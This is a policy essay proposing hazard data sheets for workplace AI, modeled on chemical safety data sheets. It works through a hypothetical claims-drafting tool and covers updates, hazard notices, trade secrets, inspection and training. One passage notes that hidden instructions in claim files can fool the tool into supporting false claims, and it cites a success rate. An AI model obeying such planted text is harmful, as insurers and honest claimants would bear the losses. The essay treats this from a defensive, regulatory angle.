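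Nobody seems to be writing such a form for whole AI systems. In its *Extended Outline* (2025), the US standards agency NIST proposes limiting a planned documentation standard to datasets and models, although the original topic could have included systems. NIST intends to submit the text for international standardisation, according to its initial public draft. In Europe, Golpayegani and colleagues noted in 2024 that the Commission's draft request for AI standards included none for documenting data, models or systems.

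The case for copying standard phrases is weaker. They made warnings consistent across chemical suppliers, but few AI hazards have published criteria that determine which providers must use a phrase. A phrase such as "May state false facts" would apply to every language model, and staff would soon ignore it. It becomes useful if the provider has to add a measured rate for a named task. A frequency is better than a percentage here, because research cited by Bogucka and colleagues found that people who struggle with numbers understand "3 out of 10" better than "30%". If nobody can measure the rate, the provider should describe the hazard in plain words and leave out "Danger" and "Warning", which imply a grading that doesn't exist.

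### The supply chain and annexes for particular uses

A legal duty to pass on the sheet at least gets it delivered. European suppliers had provided the chemical sheet in 96% of the cases where they had to. For ClaimDraft, the model's developer would inform Harbour, Harbour would write the sheet for the insurer, and the insurer would give the short page to its staff.

The first step is probably the weakest. IMDA requires companies to disclose only what is reasonably available to them and doesn't expect them to vouch for the model developer's internal testing. That is fair to a small company, but anything the developer leaves out will also be missing from the final page. *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (2024) describes model cards on Hugging Face as free text and the site's tracking of derived models as limited. Anyone can also download an open model without becoming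 a customer, so the developer may have nobody to send a correction to. The duty should therefore fall mainly on whoever sells the finished system to the employer, and commercial model developers should have a separate duty to answer that seller's questions.

Employers can change an AI product much more easily than a drum of solvent. If the insurer lets ClaimDraft send letters without a human check, Harbour's sheet no longer describes the system. Under chemical law, a company that blends a new product becomes responsible for its sheet. An employer should likewise become responsible for an AI product's sheet when it changes the model, tools, data access or approved use.

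Small changes are harder to deal with. A manager can edit the assistant's instructions in five minutes, and issuing a new sheet for every edit would be impractical. But one added sentence, such as "be strict about late claims", could cause more wrongful refusals. A reasonable compromise would be to run a short, automatic test after every edit and issue a new sheet only if the results change appreciably.

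Annexes for particular uses, like Europe's exposure scenarios, may suit AI better than they suit chemicals, because so much of AI's risk depends on the job. ClaimDraft's annex would contain the £5,000 limit and the ten minutes. Providers may find annexes hard to write, since 18% of the European chemical sheets lacked a required one. Nobody could write one for every use of a general-purpose chatbot, so the law could require annexes only for uses that the provider advertises, and let employers test other uses and write their own annexes for them.

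### Updates and the Hazards Exposure eXchange

American chemical suppliers have three months to add a new hazard to a sheet. With the same deadline, if Harbour changed its model every six weeks, two more versions could be in use before the updated sheet for the first was due. AI providers should have to update the sheet before they release a changed model.

At NACOSH's 1995 hearings on chemical sheets, George Ganak, who worked on Navy supply systems, asked for a "standard license plate" to tie each product to its sheet. He meant a barcode whose number would change whenever a change to the product required a new sheet. This is easy to do with software. ClaimDraft could show its version number and block startup until the matching page was available.

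IMDA recommends considering an update after a change of model, revised safeguards, a new feature or widespread use for an unexpected high-risk purpose. It says minor model upgrades may not need one if they make no significant difference, but the provider has to test the upgrade to know that. Staff would also learn to dismiss notices if they received too many. The specialists' version should record every change, and the handlers' page should change only when a handler needs to do or know something different.

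Some hazards are discovered after release, even though the product hasn't changed. Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat propose notifying users of these hazards through the Hazards Exposure eXchange (HEX). It adapts VEX, a format for stating whether a known security flaw affects a product. A HEX notice would identify the hazard, where it arose and the product's status (affected, unaffected, fixed or under investigation). It would give a reason for the status, for example that safeguards are in place or that the affected use was never approved.

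Suppose someone finds that the model behind ClaimDraft misreads handwritten dates. The proposed process would work like this:

1. The finder reports the problem to the model's developer.
2. If the developer accepts the report, a neutral committee gives the hazard a tracking number. If the developer refuses, an independent panel considers the dispute. It can ask for the developer's data, because a few bad answers may not be representative.
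3. An accepted hazard goes into a public database, and the developer issues an advisory.
4. Harbour checks its own product and sends the insurer a notice. ClaimDraft is "affected" if it reads handwritten forms and "unaffected" if it doesn't.

This would fill a gap, since a customer who never reorders a chemical may never hear about a new hazard. But the proposal gives developers too much control over which reports count as valid. Reporters are supposed to stay within the uses and scope stated on the model card, and a developer would probably close any other report as invalid. One of the paper's example scope statements is "This is an LLM with no protections; prompt injections are out of scope." A developer could exclude a well-known hazard with one sentence like that. The American chemical rule is better because it covers hazards in uses that the supplier can reasonably anticipate.

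HEX was also unfinished when Sidhpurwala and colleagues proposed it in 2024. They wrote that its standard reasons and other fields needed more research. A status code would mean little to a claims handler anyway, so Harbour or the insurer would have to turn it into an instruction, such as "Check handwritten dates yourself."

### Secrets and details that would help an attacker

AI providers should have to follow the American chemical rule that companies can't withhold a hazard as a trade secret. Harbour could keep its instructions to the model secret but not the higher error rate for second-language claimants. IMDA takes a similar line, letting companies withhold how a safeguard works if they explain what it protects against and how effective it has been.

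Chemical safety data sheets are a less useful guide to handling information that makes an attack easier. A dishonest claimant who knew which hidden wording fools ClaimDraft could use it to get a false claim paid. Handlers need to know that files can contain hidden instructions and what a suspicious draft looks like, but they don't need the wording. Harbour would also have a good reason to show the 7% success rate only to the insurer's security staff and to inspectors.

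Companies could abuse this exception, because almost any fault could help somebody cheat. The chemical rule lets workers' representatives request withheld information in confidence and appeal if they are refused, and the same remedy would suit AI. NABET-CWA's *CWA Calls for Trump-Era Proposals About Workplace Chemicals to Be Withdrawn* reports that a communications workers' union opposed changes to the chemical rule because they would let suppliers withhold essential hazard information from workers and emergency crews.

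### Testing and inspection

Chemical suppliers classify their own products, usually without new tests or outside review. At the NACOSH hearings, insulation manufacturers complained that the rule was biased in favour of untested products, since a company that doesn't test for hazards has none to declare. For AI, "no data, no market" would be a better starting point. A provider should have to test for the hazards in section 2 and state what it has not tested, as Harbour does at the end of section 11.

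Someone else should then check the most serious claims. *Practical Strategies to Manage AI Hazards in the Workplace* (Sadowski and Howard, 2025) lists independent audits and certification among the options for managing AI at work. The main objection is that audits are slow, and one that takes two months is of little use for a product that changes every six weeks. Auditors could examine the provider's test method before the first release and after major changes, and repeat a random selection of tests in between. Sharing test sets and costs, as Dodds suggested, would make this more affordable for small providers.

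Inspection is necessary even where suppliers mean well, since European inspectors found 35% of chemical sheets non-compliant. A chemical inspector can't repeat a cancer study, but an AI inspector could run ClaimDraft on a few hundred claims and compare its error rate with the one on the sheet. The claims would have to be new to Harbour, which could otherwise train the system on the answers. Inspectors shouldn't penalise minor errors. NACOSH recommended an advisory letter instead of a citation for minor faults that don't affect safety, if the employer corrects them within 24 hours.

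### Preventing a flood of sheets

Chemical suppliers issued safety data sheets for floor mats and light bulbs, and AI companies would have the same reasons to issue hazard sheets for products that don't need them. Many ordinary office programs now include some AI, so a cautious legal department might want sheets even for low-risk tools such as spellcheckers.

Dave Luth, who ran a company that distributed chemical sheets electronically, suggested to NACOSH that suppliers mark each sheet "Required", "Recommended" or "For Information Only". Distributors would only have to pass on those marked "Required". That would help with sorting, but the unnecessary sheets would still exist. A stricter rule for AI would reserve the official format for systems that affect decisions about people, control machinery, handle confidential records or act without approval. Providers could describe their other products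 in any other format.

Any such list will miss some uses. In insurance, the EU AI Act's high-risk list covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so it apparently doesn't cover ClaimDraft. Uses also change. If a manager cites an AI tool's meeting summaries in a disciplinary hearing, the employer's new use should trigger the duty, even if the provider never intended it.

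### Training, and testing the sheet before adoption

At the hearings, Amy Berg, a safety consultant at DuPont, said that training should concentrate on the most serious hazards and the steps workers must take, not on every possible hazard (NACOSH). That would suit training on AI too. A claims handler could practise on twenty AI drafts, three of them wrong, and see which errors they missed. Trainees could safely make mistakes in this exercise, which they couldn't do with solvents. Cost is an obvious objection, since training made up nearly half of the forecast cost of the 2012 chemical rule. The effect of practice may also fade, so employers would need to plant an occasional error in ordinary work, after telling staff that they do this and won't punish anyone for missing one.

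Governments adopted the chemical symbols before testing them. An AI scheme should test its sheets first. Researchers could randomly assign claims handlers to receive the short page, the full sheet or no sheet, have them review drafts with planted errors, and ask when they would stop and whom they would call. Participants should include people who read slowly or work in a second language.

Such a trial would need about 350 planted errors per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in the share of errors caught. If each handler saw ten errors, that would take 35 handlers per group, but one person's answers tend to resemble each other, so about 70 handlers per group would be safer.

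The trial would test the page's headings, phrases and length, which should last much longer than ClaimDraft 3.2. The results would therefore still be useful, even though the product would have changed by the time they came out and companies will say that this makes testing pointless. If handlers with the short page caught no more errors than handlers with nothing, the regulator should redesign the page before requiring thousands of employers to hand it out.
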